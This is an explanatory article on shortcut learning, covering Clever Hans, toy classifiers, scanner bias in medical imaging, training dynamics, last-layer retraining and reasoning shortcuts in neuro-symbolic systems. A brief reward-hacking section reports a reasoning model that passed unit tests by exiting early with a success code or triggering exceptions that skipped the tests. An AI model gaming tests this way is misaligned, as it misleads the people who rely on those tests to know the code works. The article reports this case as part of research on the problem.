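# Shortcut learning and whether we can know from the inside that a model reasons correctly

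## What a shortcut is and what it would mean to reason in line with the world

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine learning system to reach correct answers by a rule its designers did not intend. The rule works on the data the system learned from, and usually on new data of the same kind, but fails when conditions change. Researchers have found shortcuts in image classifiers, language models, game-playing programs and hiring software. A shortcut can give the same answers as the intended reasoning for a long time, so the subject is largely about what evidence would justify believing that a model gets its answers the right way.

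Psychologists met the same difficulty with a horse. In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, exhibited a horse named Hans that answered questions in arithmetic, spelling and music by tapping a hoof. In 1904 a commission of thirteen, including a circus manager and a vet, looked for trickery and correctly found none. In *Clever Hans* (1907), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst described the tests he used to explain the performance. Hans read number cards correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number, but in 8% of 49 trials when nobody present knew it. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could have known the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men knew the answer.

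Hans also needed to see the questioner. With large blinders on, he was right in 89% of the 56 trials where he could see the person asking and in 6% of the 35 where he could not. Earlier trials with small blinders had misled people because in 39 of the 108, nobody could tell whether he had peeked. He was right in 72% of those 39, so anyone who counted them as blind trials would have concluded that he needed no visual cue.

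Pfungst eventually found that questioners were cueing Hans without knowing it. They bent forward a little after asking, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads up very slightly when the count reached the right number, which stopped it. He then gave the cues deliberately. When he asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six such trials came out the same way. They are more informative than the percentages because they showed which rule the horse was following, while the earlier trials had only ruled out arithmetic.

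### Networks, training and distributions

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, applies a simple nonlinear function σ and passes the result on. An input x becomes h₁ = σ(W₁x), then h₂ = σ(W₂h₁), and so on up to an output f(x). The intermediate lists h₁, h₂, ... are the network's activations, which are most of what people mean by its internals. A feature is a property of the input that a network can use, such as the outline of an object or the brightness of one corner of an image.

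Training begins with more or less arbitrary weights and a set of examples, each an input xᵢ with its correct label yᵢ. A loss function measures how far the outputs are from the labels, typically as an average over the examples:

L = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

An algorithm then changes the weights in small steps that lower L. The formula for L contains inputs, outputs and labels, but no term for h₁ or h₂, so two networks with the same outputs on the training examples have the same loss, whatever they compute in between. Which of them training tends to find depends on biases in the data and the training method.

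Developers usually hold back part of their data to test the model. This test is in distribution because the held-back examples come from the same source as the training examples. Images from a different hospital, camera or decade would be out of distribution. Testing on ten thousand random held-back images measures the model's accuracy on that source to within about one percentage point. Testing on more of them narrows this margin but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about accuracy on images from other sources.

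### Where a shortcut sits among decision rules

The standard definition comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. Shortcuts, on their account, are decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks and fail to carry over to harder conditions, such as those of real use. A decision rule here is any mapping from inputs to outputs, and they arrange the possible rules in nested classes:

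all rules ⊃ rules that fit the training data ⊃ rules that also pass an in-distribution test ⊃ the intended rule

A rule that fits the training data but fails the ordinary in-distribution test is overfitted, because it relies on peculiarities of the training examples. A shortcut passes that test but still differs from the intended rule, and only out-of-distribution data will show the difference.

In a toy example from Geirhos and colleagues, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: go by shape, count white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by location. All three also work on new pictures with the same layout. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network with three fully connected layers, and it learned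 to go by location. On pictures where location no longer predicted the object, its performance fell to the level of random guessing.

Nothing in those training pictures marks shape as the right answer. Shape is the intended rule only because the people who set the task wanted a shape detector. If they had wanted a location detector, shape would have been the shortcut. More data of the same kind therefore does not help, and anyone who claims that a model uses the intended rule needs to say what that rule is.

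### A network that diagnosed by scanner

The best-documented real cases come from medical imaging. Geirhos and colleagues recount an older case in which a pneumonia detector learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, partly from a metal token on the image, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) describes a COVID-19 classifier built on a pretrained X-ray model. Its balanced accuracy was a respectable 88.6%, but on one of its two data sources it classified 40% of the patients without COVID-19 as positive. The pretrained model had been matching X-rays partly by the text printed on them.

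*Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) follows the effect from the equipment to the network's layers. The study used photoacoustic imaging, which sends laser pulses into tissue and records the ultrasound they produce. Two scanners of the same model provided calf images of 295 people, 153 of whom had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs. Each scanner left its own traces in the images, such as streaks from broken or mistimed sensors, and the team first corrected the defects they knew about.

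After the corrections, a network could still tell the two scanners apart perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5.) When the network was given a patch of image three millimetres square, the AUROC was still 0.98. The disease was much harder to detect, with an AUROC of about 0.77.

Bender and colleagues then trained disease classifiers on datasets in which they set the correlation between scanner and illness, from none (0) to perfect (1 or −1). The classifier trained at −0.5 did well on test sets with the same correlation and got steadily worse as the correlation weakened and reversed. A classifier trained at 0 performed consistently across all the test sets. With a perfect correlation, the classifier labelled everyone scanned on one machine ill and everyone scanned on the other healthy.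 Some bias was visible at a correlation strength of 0.25, which a real multi-hospital study could reach by accident if one hospital has sicker patients.

They also measured how strongly the activations in each layer depended on the scanner and on the patient's health. Early layers carried scanner information in every network. In deeper layers, the dependence on the scanner grew if scanner and health were strongly correlated in the training data, but it faded and became weaker than the dependence on health if the correlation was weak. The two scanners were different versions of the same scanner model, so some of the difference between them may come from the version rather than the individual machine.

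The classifier trained at zero correlation diagnosed fairly even though its early layers contained scanner information. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) makes the general point that being able to read the hospital or scanner off a model's activations does not show that the model relies on it.

A model's reliance on a shortcut can show up when a change in its training data changes which cases it gets wrong. In *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026) trained a network to tell two types of lung cancer apart on tissue slides, without slides from one of the contributing centres. On that centre's slides, the network misclassified 48 of 256 cases of the first type and 149 of 257 of the second. When they added the centre's slides of the second type to the training set, errors on that type dropped to 2, but errors on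 the first type rose to 198. The network had apparently learned to associate this centre's slides with the second type. The effect varied across the centres and network designs they tried, from slight to about as large as this.

Large pretrained models still have this problem. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten models that other developers build on for tissue slides, and found their activations organised more by medical centre than by biology. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues, 2026) found that the centre information carries through to predictions about whole slides. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), extra training reduced the problem, raising an index of robustness to hospital differences in every model tested, towards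 about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Right answers, valid steps and grounded variables

A model can "get it right" in three senses. Its answer can be correct. Its internal steps can be valid, meaning that the answer would follow from them if the internal variables meant what people take them to mean. And those variables can actually stand for those things in the world, which is called grounding.

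A lamp with two switches illustrates the difference. The lamp is on exactly when one switch is up and the other is down. A system sees a photograph that shows the switches but not the lamp, and has to say whether the lamp is on. Let a = 1 when the left switch is up and 0 when it is down, and define b the same way for the right switch. The intended rule is to read a and b from the photograph and answer "on" when a ≠ b.

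Suppose a network is trained to tell whether a lamp is lit, and in every training photograph the wall is bright exactly when the lamp is on. The network can answer correctly every time from the wall's brightness, without using the positions of the switches that control the lamp. But this reasoning isn't valid, and the network will answer wrongly when sunlight brightens the wall while the lamp is off.

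Now suppose the network does compute two values and compare them, but inverts both, so that p = 1 − a and q = 1 − b. Since p ≠ q exactly when a ≠ b, the comparison is valid and the network answers correctly for every possible photograph of these switches. But an engineer who labels p "left switch up" has it backwards, and anyone who reuses p to check whether the left switch is up will get the wrong answer. Neuro-symbolic systems use a neural network to turn raw input into symbols and a logical component to reason over them. In these systems, a wrong grounding of this kind is called a reasoning shortcut.

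The fault can also lie in the step alone. A network might read a and b correctly but answer "on" when at least one switch is up, which is correct unless a photograph shows both up. If the network instead reverses only one of the two values, a valid comparison gives the wrong answer every time.

The doubly reversed network is an awkward case for the nested classes of rule, which sort rules by their outputs. On the question about the lamp, it falls in the same class as the intended rule, and no out-of-distribution photograph will change that. Grounding is also hard to check in practice. *Mask of Truth*, a study of networks that read medical images with parts covered up, notes that in eye photographs a network could focus on the correct region and still not use the correct feature there.

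### What mechanistic confidence adds to a test score

Mechanistic confidence is justified belief, based on a model's internal workings, that the model reaches its answers by the intended reasoning. A good test score is evidence that the model answers correctly on inputs like those in the test. Mechanistic confidence concerns the steps of the reasoning and their grounding, and it would be useful because it would give a reason to expect correct answers on inputs nobody has tried.

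How much that matters depends on how the model is used. If the lamp detector will only report on the lamp, the reversed variables do no harm, and a long run of varied tests is probably all its owner needs. There is a stronger case for looking inside when conditions will change in ways no one can list in advance, or when other systems will reuse the internal variables. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), adds two more cases. One is when guarantees must hold beyond the tested inputs, and the other is when someone needs to show that a capability is absent, since tests of behaviour can only confirm that one is present.

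When the evidence doesn't settle whether a model uses a shortcut, Geirhos and colleagues propose a default borrowed from animal psychology, which is not to credit the model with a high-level ability if shortcut learning would adequately explain its performance. This seems right as a rule about who has to produce the evidence, but it is not evidence that a given model uses a shortcut. Under this rule, a model that reasons exactly as intended would also be suspected of using one until someone examined it.

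Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis of a model's internals can find a real pathway from input to answer and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. In the lamp detector, someone might find the comparison of the two switches, confirm that changing either value changes the answer, and never notice that the brightness of the wall also affects the output.

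## How training comes to prefer a shortcut

The loss depends only on a network's outputs, so a shortcut that fits the training data as well as the intended rule has the same loss. Which one the network learns depends on its architecture, the algorithm that adjusts its weights, and details of the data such as how large each feature is. A classifier with two weights is enough to show how these factors affect which rule it learns.

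### A classifier with two features

Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let each input consist of two numbers. The core feature c equals y. The shortcut feature s equals 3y, so it carries the same information on a larger scale. The classifier computes

f = w₁c + w₂s

and answers with the sign of f. Its loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−yf)), the usual choice for logistic regression. The product yf is the margin, which is positive when the answer is right and grows as the classifier becomes more confident in it. Both weights start at zero.

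Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss, which here is proportional to the size of the weight's feature. Each step changes w₂ three times as much as w₁, so w₂ = 3w₁ throughout training. The core feature then contributes w₁ to the margin and the shortcut contributes 3w₂ = 9w₁, a 1 to 9 ratio that more training doesn't change. The shortcut's larger scale counts twice because it increases the learned weight and also the feature value which that weight multiplies.

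The model classifies every training example correctly. If the shortcut reverses at test time, so that s = −3y, the margin becomes w₁ − 9w₁ = −8w₁ and every answer is wrong, even though the core feature still predicts the label perfectly.

All pairs of weights with the same value of w₁ + 3w₂ have the same training loss. One of them has w₂ = 0 and would survive the reversal. Gradient descent from zero arrives at a different pair, and changes to the set-up would move it to others:

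- **The optimiser.** Adam, a popular algorithm that largely cancels out differences in gradient size, would keep the two weights about equal, for a ratio of 1 to 3.
- **The data.** If the shortcut were y/3 instead of 3y, the ratio would be 9 to 1 in favour of the core feature.
- **The architecture.** Suppose each weight is the product of two trained numbers that start at 0.1, as in a simple two-layer network. Growth then compounds, and by the time w₂ reaches 1 the ratio is about 1 to 65.

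### A shortcut that is right 95% of the time

Real shortcuts usually have exceptions. Let s = 3y in 95% of the training examples and −3y in the other 5%. When the weights are zero, all examples pull equally hard, so the exceptions cancel only a little of the pull on w₂, leaving 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 2.7, compared with 1 on w₁. The contributions of w₁ and w₂ to the output therefore start out at a ratio of about 1 to 8, and the classifier gets the 95% right and the exceptions wrong.

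*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a general condition of this kind. In its model of the data, a network learns the shortcut faster at first if βₛ(2α − 1) > β_c, where βₛ is the strength of the shortcut, β_c is the strength of the other feature, and α is the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. In the two-feature example, the shortcut's contribution initially grows at a rate of 9(2α − 1) and the other feature's at a rate of 1, so the shortcut's grows faster if it agrees with the label in more than about 56% of examples.

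The shortcut's lead doesn't last, because examples with a large margin have little effect on the gradient and the exceptions matter more as training goes on. Their margin is w₁ − 3w₂, which is positive only if the core feature outweighs the shortcut. With a step size of 0.1, the classifier gets 95% of the examples right after the first step but needs more than 200 steps to get the rest right. On test data where the shortcut is always reversed, the classifier's accuracy would be zero until then and 100% afterwards.

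In the long run, the weights approach the direction of the maximum-margin solution, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible for weights of a given overall size. The smallest margin here is w₁ − 3|w₂|, which is largest when w₂ = 0, so this solution gives the shortcut no weight.

The shortcut's relative influence shrinks very slowly, though. Its contribution settles at about 1.5, while the core feature's keeps growing roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. At the same step size, the core feature would need more than fifty million steps to contribute ten times as much as the shortcut. Practical training stops far short of such limits. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) retrained the final layers of image and language networks and found that these layers had not reached the maximum-margin solution after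 ten times the usual number of steps.

So a developer who stops training as soon as accuracy looks good may stop while the shortcut still dominates. Longer training would fix that in this example, but the example is a poor guide to larger problems. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) point out that the maximum-margin classifier ignores the shortcut in a two-feature dataset like this one. When they replaced the single core feature with a detailed representation of handwritten digits, the classifier no longer ignored the shortcut. The more strongly the shortcut correlated with the label in training, the less accurate the classifier was on data where that correlation was reversed.

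Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, show that the toy result fails after a few changes to the setup. They kept a linear classifier and a perfect core feature, made the shortcut ten times as large and right 90% of the time, and added 298 coordinates of random noise to each input. After 50,000 passes over 1,000 examples, the classifier got every training example right. On test data where the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%.

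The classifier can also handle the exceptions by memorising their noise. Adding one exception's noise pattern to its weights raises that example's margin by about 298, the sum of 298 squares that average one. The margin of any other example changes by only about 17, the square root of 298, up or down at random. So the classifier can use the shortcut for most examples and memorised noise for the rest. Puli and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature if the shortcut is large enough, the exceptions few enough and the noise coordinates numerous enough. Under those conditions, training for longer brings the classifier closer to a solution that depends on the shortcut.

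### Predictive features and available ones

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of a feature that earlier work had often conflated. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data, and availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. The 3 in the two-feature example is unrelated to the shortcut's predictivity.

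Hermann and colleagues tested the two independently with artificial data. Each example had a core feature that indicated the correct label 90% of the time and a shortcut that did so no more often. They embedded both in a list of 100 numbers and made the shortcut more available by multiplying it by some factor. Since both features were imperfect, the best classifier would use both. They therefore measured bias as how much more a model relied on the shortcut than the best classifier would, on a scale from −1 to 1.

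When the features were equally predictive, networks preferred the more available one. They also preferred a less predictive shortcut when it was amplified enough. For example, they were biased towards a shortcut that was right 85% of the time when its scale was 64 times that of the core feature. The bias grew with network depth.

Hermann and colleagues found the same effect in images. They drew a circle and a square whose colours stood for the two features, and trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, to classify the pictures. When the circle covered four times the area of the square, the network relied too much on the circle's colour, even when it was the less predictive feature. This may partly explain why image classifiers so often rely on the background, which usually fills more of the picture than the object does. On Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds pasted onto land or water scenes,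 making the bird larger or removing the colour from the background improved accuracy on birds in the wrong surroundings.

Linear models showed little bias in these experiments, which seems to conflict with the 1 to 9 ratio above. This is probably because the classes overlapped in this data, which left a single best linear classifier that training could reach whatever the scale of the features. When two features each predict the label perfectly, many classifiers are equally good, and the scale of the features determines which one training reaches.

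### Availability and the neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, gives a more exact account of what makes a feature easy to learn. For two inputs x and x′ it is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where ∇f(x) lists how much the output for x would change if each weight changed slightly. K therefore measures how far a training step on x′ moves the output for x. In extremely wide networks K stays almost constant during training, which makes the course of training possible to calculate. With a squared-error loss, the errors on the training set split into separate patterns, the eigenvectors of K. Each pattern shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the step size, t is time and λ is the eigenvalue of that pattern. Patterns with large eigenvalues disappear first.

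For a linear classifier, K is the product x · x′. The two-feature example with 5% exceptions has two patterns, with eigenvalues of about 9.83 and 0.17. The error along the first, which is mostly the shortcut, shrinks more than fifty times as fast as the error along the second.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) extends this to data that falls into clusters, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. (An eigenfunction is the counterpart of an eigenvector when the data is a continuous distribution.) In a linear network, features that correspond to larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them sooner. If the shortcut defines the larger clusters, the network learns it first.

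They also ask how much influence a feature keeps once training is over. If the centres of the clusters are at right angles to one another, the feature for cluster k ends up with a weight of size

π‖μ‖ / (V + π‖μ‖²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, μ is its centre and V is the average variance within clusters. Take two clusters centred at distance 1 from the origin, one with 45% of the data and the other with 5%. With no variance, both get a weight of 1. With a variance of 0.1, the weights are 0.82 and 0.33. The advantage of the large cluster is permanent, but only because the examples are scattered around their centres.

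This result is relevant to a remedy proposed by Puli and colleagues, who designed loss functions that discourage margins above a certain size and so push all examples towards the same margin. In their linear example, where the core feature has no noise, only a classifier that uses the core feature alone can give every example the same margin. But Lim and colleagues show that, in their clustered data, a strong penalty on large outputs leads to the same weights as squared-error training, and those weights still favour the shortcut. The pull towards large margins is therefore one of several causes of shortcut learning.

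The scatter also helps explain a disagreement about linear networks. Hermann and colleagues prove from the same kernel that availability does not bias linear networks, but they assume that the variance is small. Their measure also registers bias only as a change in the mix of eigenfunctions. Under that assumption a linear network has only one eigenfunction, so the measure shows no bias even though that eigenfunction can weight the features 1 to 9. For networks with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, they derive a bias towards the more available of two equally predictive features. That proof uses an approximate kernel and gives the direction of the bias but not its size in a real network.

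To test the theory on ordinary networks, Lim and colleagues measured how closely different labellings of the images aligned with the top eigenvectors of a pretrained ResNet-18's kernel. On Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the shortcut labels aligned better than the true ones. This alignment is more informative than the match between the shortcut labels and the network's predictions, because the researchers had found those labels by inspecting the predictions.

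### Noise in the optimiser

Most training computes each step from a small random batch of examples, which makes the steps noisy. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, argue that this noise counteracts shortcut learning. In their model, each training example is a player that pushes the weights in one of two directions, strengthening either a part of the network that detects the core feature or a part that detects the shortcut. The player's payoff is the drop in its own loss. Directions with higher payoffs spread among the examples, and occasionally an example switches direction at random.

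If every step uses the whole dataset, a few examples that push towards the core feature have almost no effect on the update, and eventually all examples push towards the shortcut. In a small batch, the same few examples can make up a sizeable part of the update and so move the model towards the core feature. Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the model then learns the core feature over the shortcut.

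They tried both methods on handwritten digits, with 0–4 as one class and 5–9 as the other, coloured so that colour matched the class 90% of the time. Both networks reached 100% accuracy on the training data. After whole-dataset training, the examples' gradients still grouped by colour, but after training with batches of 128, they grouped by digit class. Accuracy on ordinary test data was 97.10% with whole-dataset training and 98.06% with batches of 128.

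That difference is small, and it was measured on in-distribution data, where a shortcut does little harm. Small batches also allow many more updates per pass through the data, and in the two-feature example extra updates weaken the shortcut even without noise. The proofs assume that separate parts of the network handle the two features. Li and colleagues support this assumption with one small network, in which three of the 32 neurons in the last hidden layer responded to the digit and one to the colour. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) provides some independent support for the general idea, reporting that larger training steps make networks more robust to shortcuts.

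By contrast, reliance on colour increased when Li and colleagues added random noise to the images, which fits Puli and colleagues' account of memorised exceptions.

### Where the shortcut sits

If a shortcut occupied one layer, an engineer could look for it there and perhaps remove it. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) tested whether shortcuts are confined to particular layers. They trained pairs of networks, one on clean data and the other partly on data with a shortcut. The networks in each pair shared some layers, so the researchers could choose which layers learned from which data. They divided four kinds of image network into six blocks each and used three datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA, and small photographs with a digit in the corner as a watermark.

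Training a ResNet-18 on images with a watermark that almost always matched the label raised its error on clean test images from 4.3% to 25.3%. When one block learned from the watermarked images and the other five from clean ones, the error hardly rose. Added together, the six separate effects came to about 11% of the full increase. The shortcut depended on several blocks having learned from the same skewed data.

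Tsoy and Konstantinov then trained progressively more of the blocks on skewed data, starting from the input. The last block, a single linear layer, accounted for 67% to 88% of the increase in error across the networks they fine-tuned on the strongest shortcuts. Training only that layer on clean data would have removed most of that increase, lowering the watermarked ResNet-18's error from 25.3% to about 9%.

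They call this effect the forgetting of core features. "Forgetting" is too strong a word for the last layer. A last layer trained on clean data could still get the right answer from the activations below it, so those activations must still have contained the core feature.

Information about the shortcut entered the networks earlier, at a depth that varied with the kind of shortcut. In one network, the second and third blocks accounted for about 80% of the watermark's effect. For CelebA, where the shortcut was to infer hair colour from gender, the fifth block accounted for roughly 60% of the effect in all four networks. So a repair that targets particular layers would have to be designed for each case.

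### Core features that get little weight

A network can learn the core feature but make little use of it. Earlier research had found that image classifiers that rely on texture still encode some information about shape. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed how much a network can improve by using such neglected information. They used the Waterbirds dataset, where only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a bird against the wrong background. A normally trained network had an average accuracy of 98.1%, weighted by how common each combination of bird and background was in training, but an accuracy of only 74.9% on the combination it handled worst.

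They then replaced the last layer with one trained on a small set of images in which all four combinations were equally common, and left the rest of the network unchanged. Accuracy on the worst combination rose to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell to 94.2%. The lower layers had already been computing what was needed to recognise the birds.

A more extreme test used training images in which the background always matched the bird. The network scored 38.4% on the worst combination of bird and background, but about 94% when the birds appeared on plain grey. These networks had been pretrained on a large collection of photographs, so they may have already learned a good deal about birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on pictures with an easy image on top and a harder one below. When the easy half always matched the label, the networks relied on it completely.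 A new last layer could still recover the harder half if it showed digits or clothing. It did much less well with photographs of cars and trucks, so a core feature can be too hard to learn when a perfect shortcut is available.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined last-layer retraining on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst-performing group while leaving the model susceptible to the shortcut.

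Other researchers had reported gains even when the new layer learned from data as unbalanced as the original, which suggested that retraining itself helped. Hill and colleagues tested this by varying the balance in both stages while holding the amount of data fixed. Retraining helped substantially only when the second dataset was better balanced than the first. The improvement therefore came from the better balance, and balancing data on purpose requires some idea of what the shortcut is.

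The Waterbirds network failed even though it contained nearly everything it needed to succeed, so finding the core feature in a network's activations is weak evidence that the network uses it. The same was true of scanner information in the medical networks.

### Reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. The reward is a measure of success that a computer can calculate, such as whether a program passes its tests. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the intended task. It has the same structure as shortcut learning, because the reward measures the result and not how the system reached it.

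*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which OpenAI trained a reasoning model on programming tasks and used unit tests to check its code. The model found two ways to pass without solving the problem. It could make the program exit early with a code that signals success, before all the tests had run, or raise an exception that caused the testing software to skip the tests. An early exit earned the same reward as working code and was often much easier to write.

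In the earlier examples, the shortcut was already in the training data, where someone could in principle have found it beforehand. Here the model discovered it by trial and error. Training makes rewarded actions more frequent, so a hack that was rare at first can become the usual way of completing the task.

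## Reasoning shortcuts in systems that combine a neural network with logic

The networks discussed so far had to learn every step from input to answer. In a neuro-symbolic system, the designers write the rules that lead from concepts to the answer, and the neural network only has to recognise the concepts in the input. The network can still map inputs to the wrong concepts, and such reasoning shortcuts are hard to rule out.

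### From image to answer

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain the subject with a simplified driving system, which looks at a dashcam image and decides whether the car should stop. The designers' rule is to stop exactly when there is a pedestrian or a red light. The system processes an image as follows:

1. The concept extractor, a neural network, assigns a probability to each concept, for instance 0.9 to "red light" and 0.2 to "pedestrian".
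2. Treating the two as independent, the system works out how likely each combination is: 0.72 for a red light alone, 0.02 for a pedestrian alone, 0.18 for both and 0.08 for neither.
3. The inference layer applies the rule to each combination and adds up the probabilities of those that lead to "stop". Here they come to 0.92, so the car stops.

In general, the probability of answer y for image x is

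P(y | x) = Σ P(c | x)

where the sum runs over every combination of concepts c from which the rules give y. DeepProbLog, a programming language that joins neural networks to probabilistic logic, works this way. Other designs handle uncertain concepts differently, or use the rules only as a penalty during training.

Developers usually train such a system on images labelled only "stop" or "go", because labelling every concept in every image is expensive. Training adjusts the extractor to make the correct answer more probable but does not change the rule.

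This design is appealing because the answer always follows from the concepts, so the steps are valid. It also lets a person look up which concepts led to a decision, and a developer can reuse the extractor with a different set of rules. But naming a variable "pedestrian" doesn't ensure that the concept is correctly grounded. The variable holds one output of a neural network, not a value set by the programmer as in an ordinary program, and training ties that output to pedestrians only through its effect on the answer.

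If the extractor swaps the two concepts and assigns 0.2 to "red light" and 0.9 to "pedestrian" for the same image, the probability of "stop" is still 0.92. The loss is also unchanged, so it provides no signal for correcting the mistake.

### The pedestrian and the red light

An extractor that always swaps the two concepts gives the right answer for every possible scene, so even a dataset with every combination of pedestrians and red lights would not expose it. The fault appears when the rules change, as when Marconato and colleagues add an exception for emergencies that lets the car proceed if there are no pedestrians on the street.

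| Scene | Swapped reading | Ordinary rule, either reading | Emergency, correct reading | Emergency, swapped reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | Clear road | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stop | Go | Stop |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stop | Stop | Go |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop | Stop |

In an emergency, the car with the swapped concepts waits at an empty crossing and drives on when someone is in the road, even though the new rule is correct and the car follows it exactly. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) gives an earlier version of the example, in which the extractor is used in an ambulance that may cross red lights, with the same result.

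The error can also make a car too cautious. *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that confuses red lights with cars ahead. Its developers reuse the extractor to decide whether the car may turn right, which depends only on whether another car is in the way. The car then stops at red lights even when no car is blocking the turn.

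Even under the original rule, the swapped system explains its decisions incorrectly. When it stops for a pedestrian, it reports a red light. Formal verification has the same weakness. An engineer might prove that the car always stops when the "pedestrian" variable is on, but the proof would apply to people in the road only if the variable stood for them.

As with the reversed lamp detector, none of this matters to someone who only needs correct answers under the original rules.

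### Two sums and sixty groundings

Swapping two concepts is a simple error, and a small arithmetic task shows how many others there can be. A system sees two handwritten digits and has to give their sum. Its inference layer adds correctly, and one extractor reads each image by itself. The training data, in an example from Marconato and colleagues, contains just two sums:

4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5

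We assume that the extractor reads all images of the same digit the same way. It can read the 4 as any digit from 0 to 9, as long as it reads the 5 as the digit that makes the sum 9, which gives 10 possibilities. For the second sum, it can read the 3 as any digit from 0 to 5, which gives 6 possibilities. These choices are independent, so 60 groundings fit the training data, of which one is correct and 59 are shortcuts.

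With one shortcut, the system reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. It computes the first sum, 4 + 5, as 3 + 6 = 9 and the second, 3 + 2, as 1 + 4 = 5, so both answers are right although it misreads every digit. If it then has to add 4 and 3, it computes 3 + 1 and answers 4 instead of 7.

Adding two more sums to the training data removes all the shortcuts:

5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8

Only 5 makes 10 when added to itself, so the extractor has to read 5 correctly. The sum 4 + 5 = 9 then determines how it reads 4, the sum 5 + 3 = 8 determines how it reads 3, and 3 + 2 = 5 determines how it reads 2.

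The pair of fives is essential because the other three sums alone would leave six groundings. The extractor could read 4 and 3 too high by some amount and 5 and 2 too low by the same amount. For example, it might read 4 as 5, 3 as 4, 5 as 4 and 2 as 1. Each of the three sums pairs a digit that is too high with one that is too low, so the errors cancel. They don't cancel when the system adds 5 to itself, because both errors go in the same direction.

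Extra data therefore helps if it contains combinations that the remaining shortcuts get wrong. A million more images of 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 would leave all 60 groundings in place. Labelling the concepts directly can also establish what they mean. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) proposes labelling one image of each digit.

### Counting the shortcuts

The general theory compares the true concepts in an image with the ones the extractor reports. Let g be the list of true concepts, such as (4, 5), and let f(x) be the extractor's output for image x, which assigns a probability to each possible list. Averaging f(x) over all images whose true concepts are g gives a map from true to learned concepts:

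α(g) = average of f(x) over images x with true concepts g

If the extractor always outputs the same concepts, with certainty, for images that share the same true concepts, then α maps each list of concepts to a single list and is called deterministic. The correct grounding is the identity, α(g) = g. The shortcut in the digit example has α(4, 5) = (3, 6).

Write β(c) for the answer that the rules give for concepts c. A grounding fits the training data if replacing the true concepts by the learned ones never changes the answer. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* turned this into a formula for the number of deterministic shortcuts:

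number of shortcuts = (number of maps α with β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data) − 1

The count includes only maps that the extractor can learn, and the 1 stands for the correct grounding. For the two sums above, the result is 60 − 1 = 59.

The rules affect the number of possible shortcuts by determining how many concept combinations share an answer. In a task with two yes-or-no concepts, if the answer is 2c₁ + c₂, each of the four combinations gives a different answer, so no shortcut is possible. If the answer is "c₁ or c₂", three combinations give "yes", and the extractor can confuse them without changing the answer.

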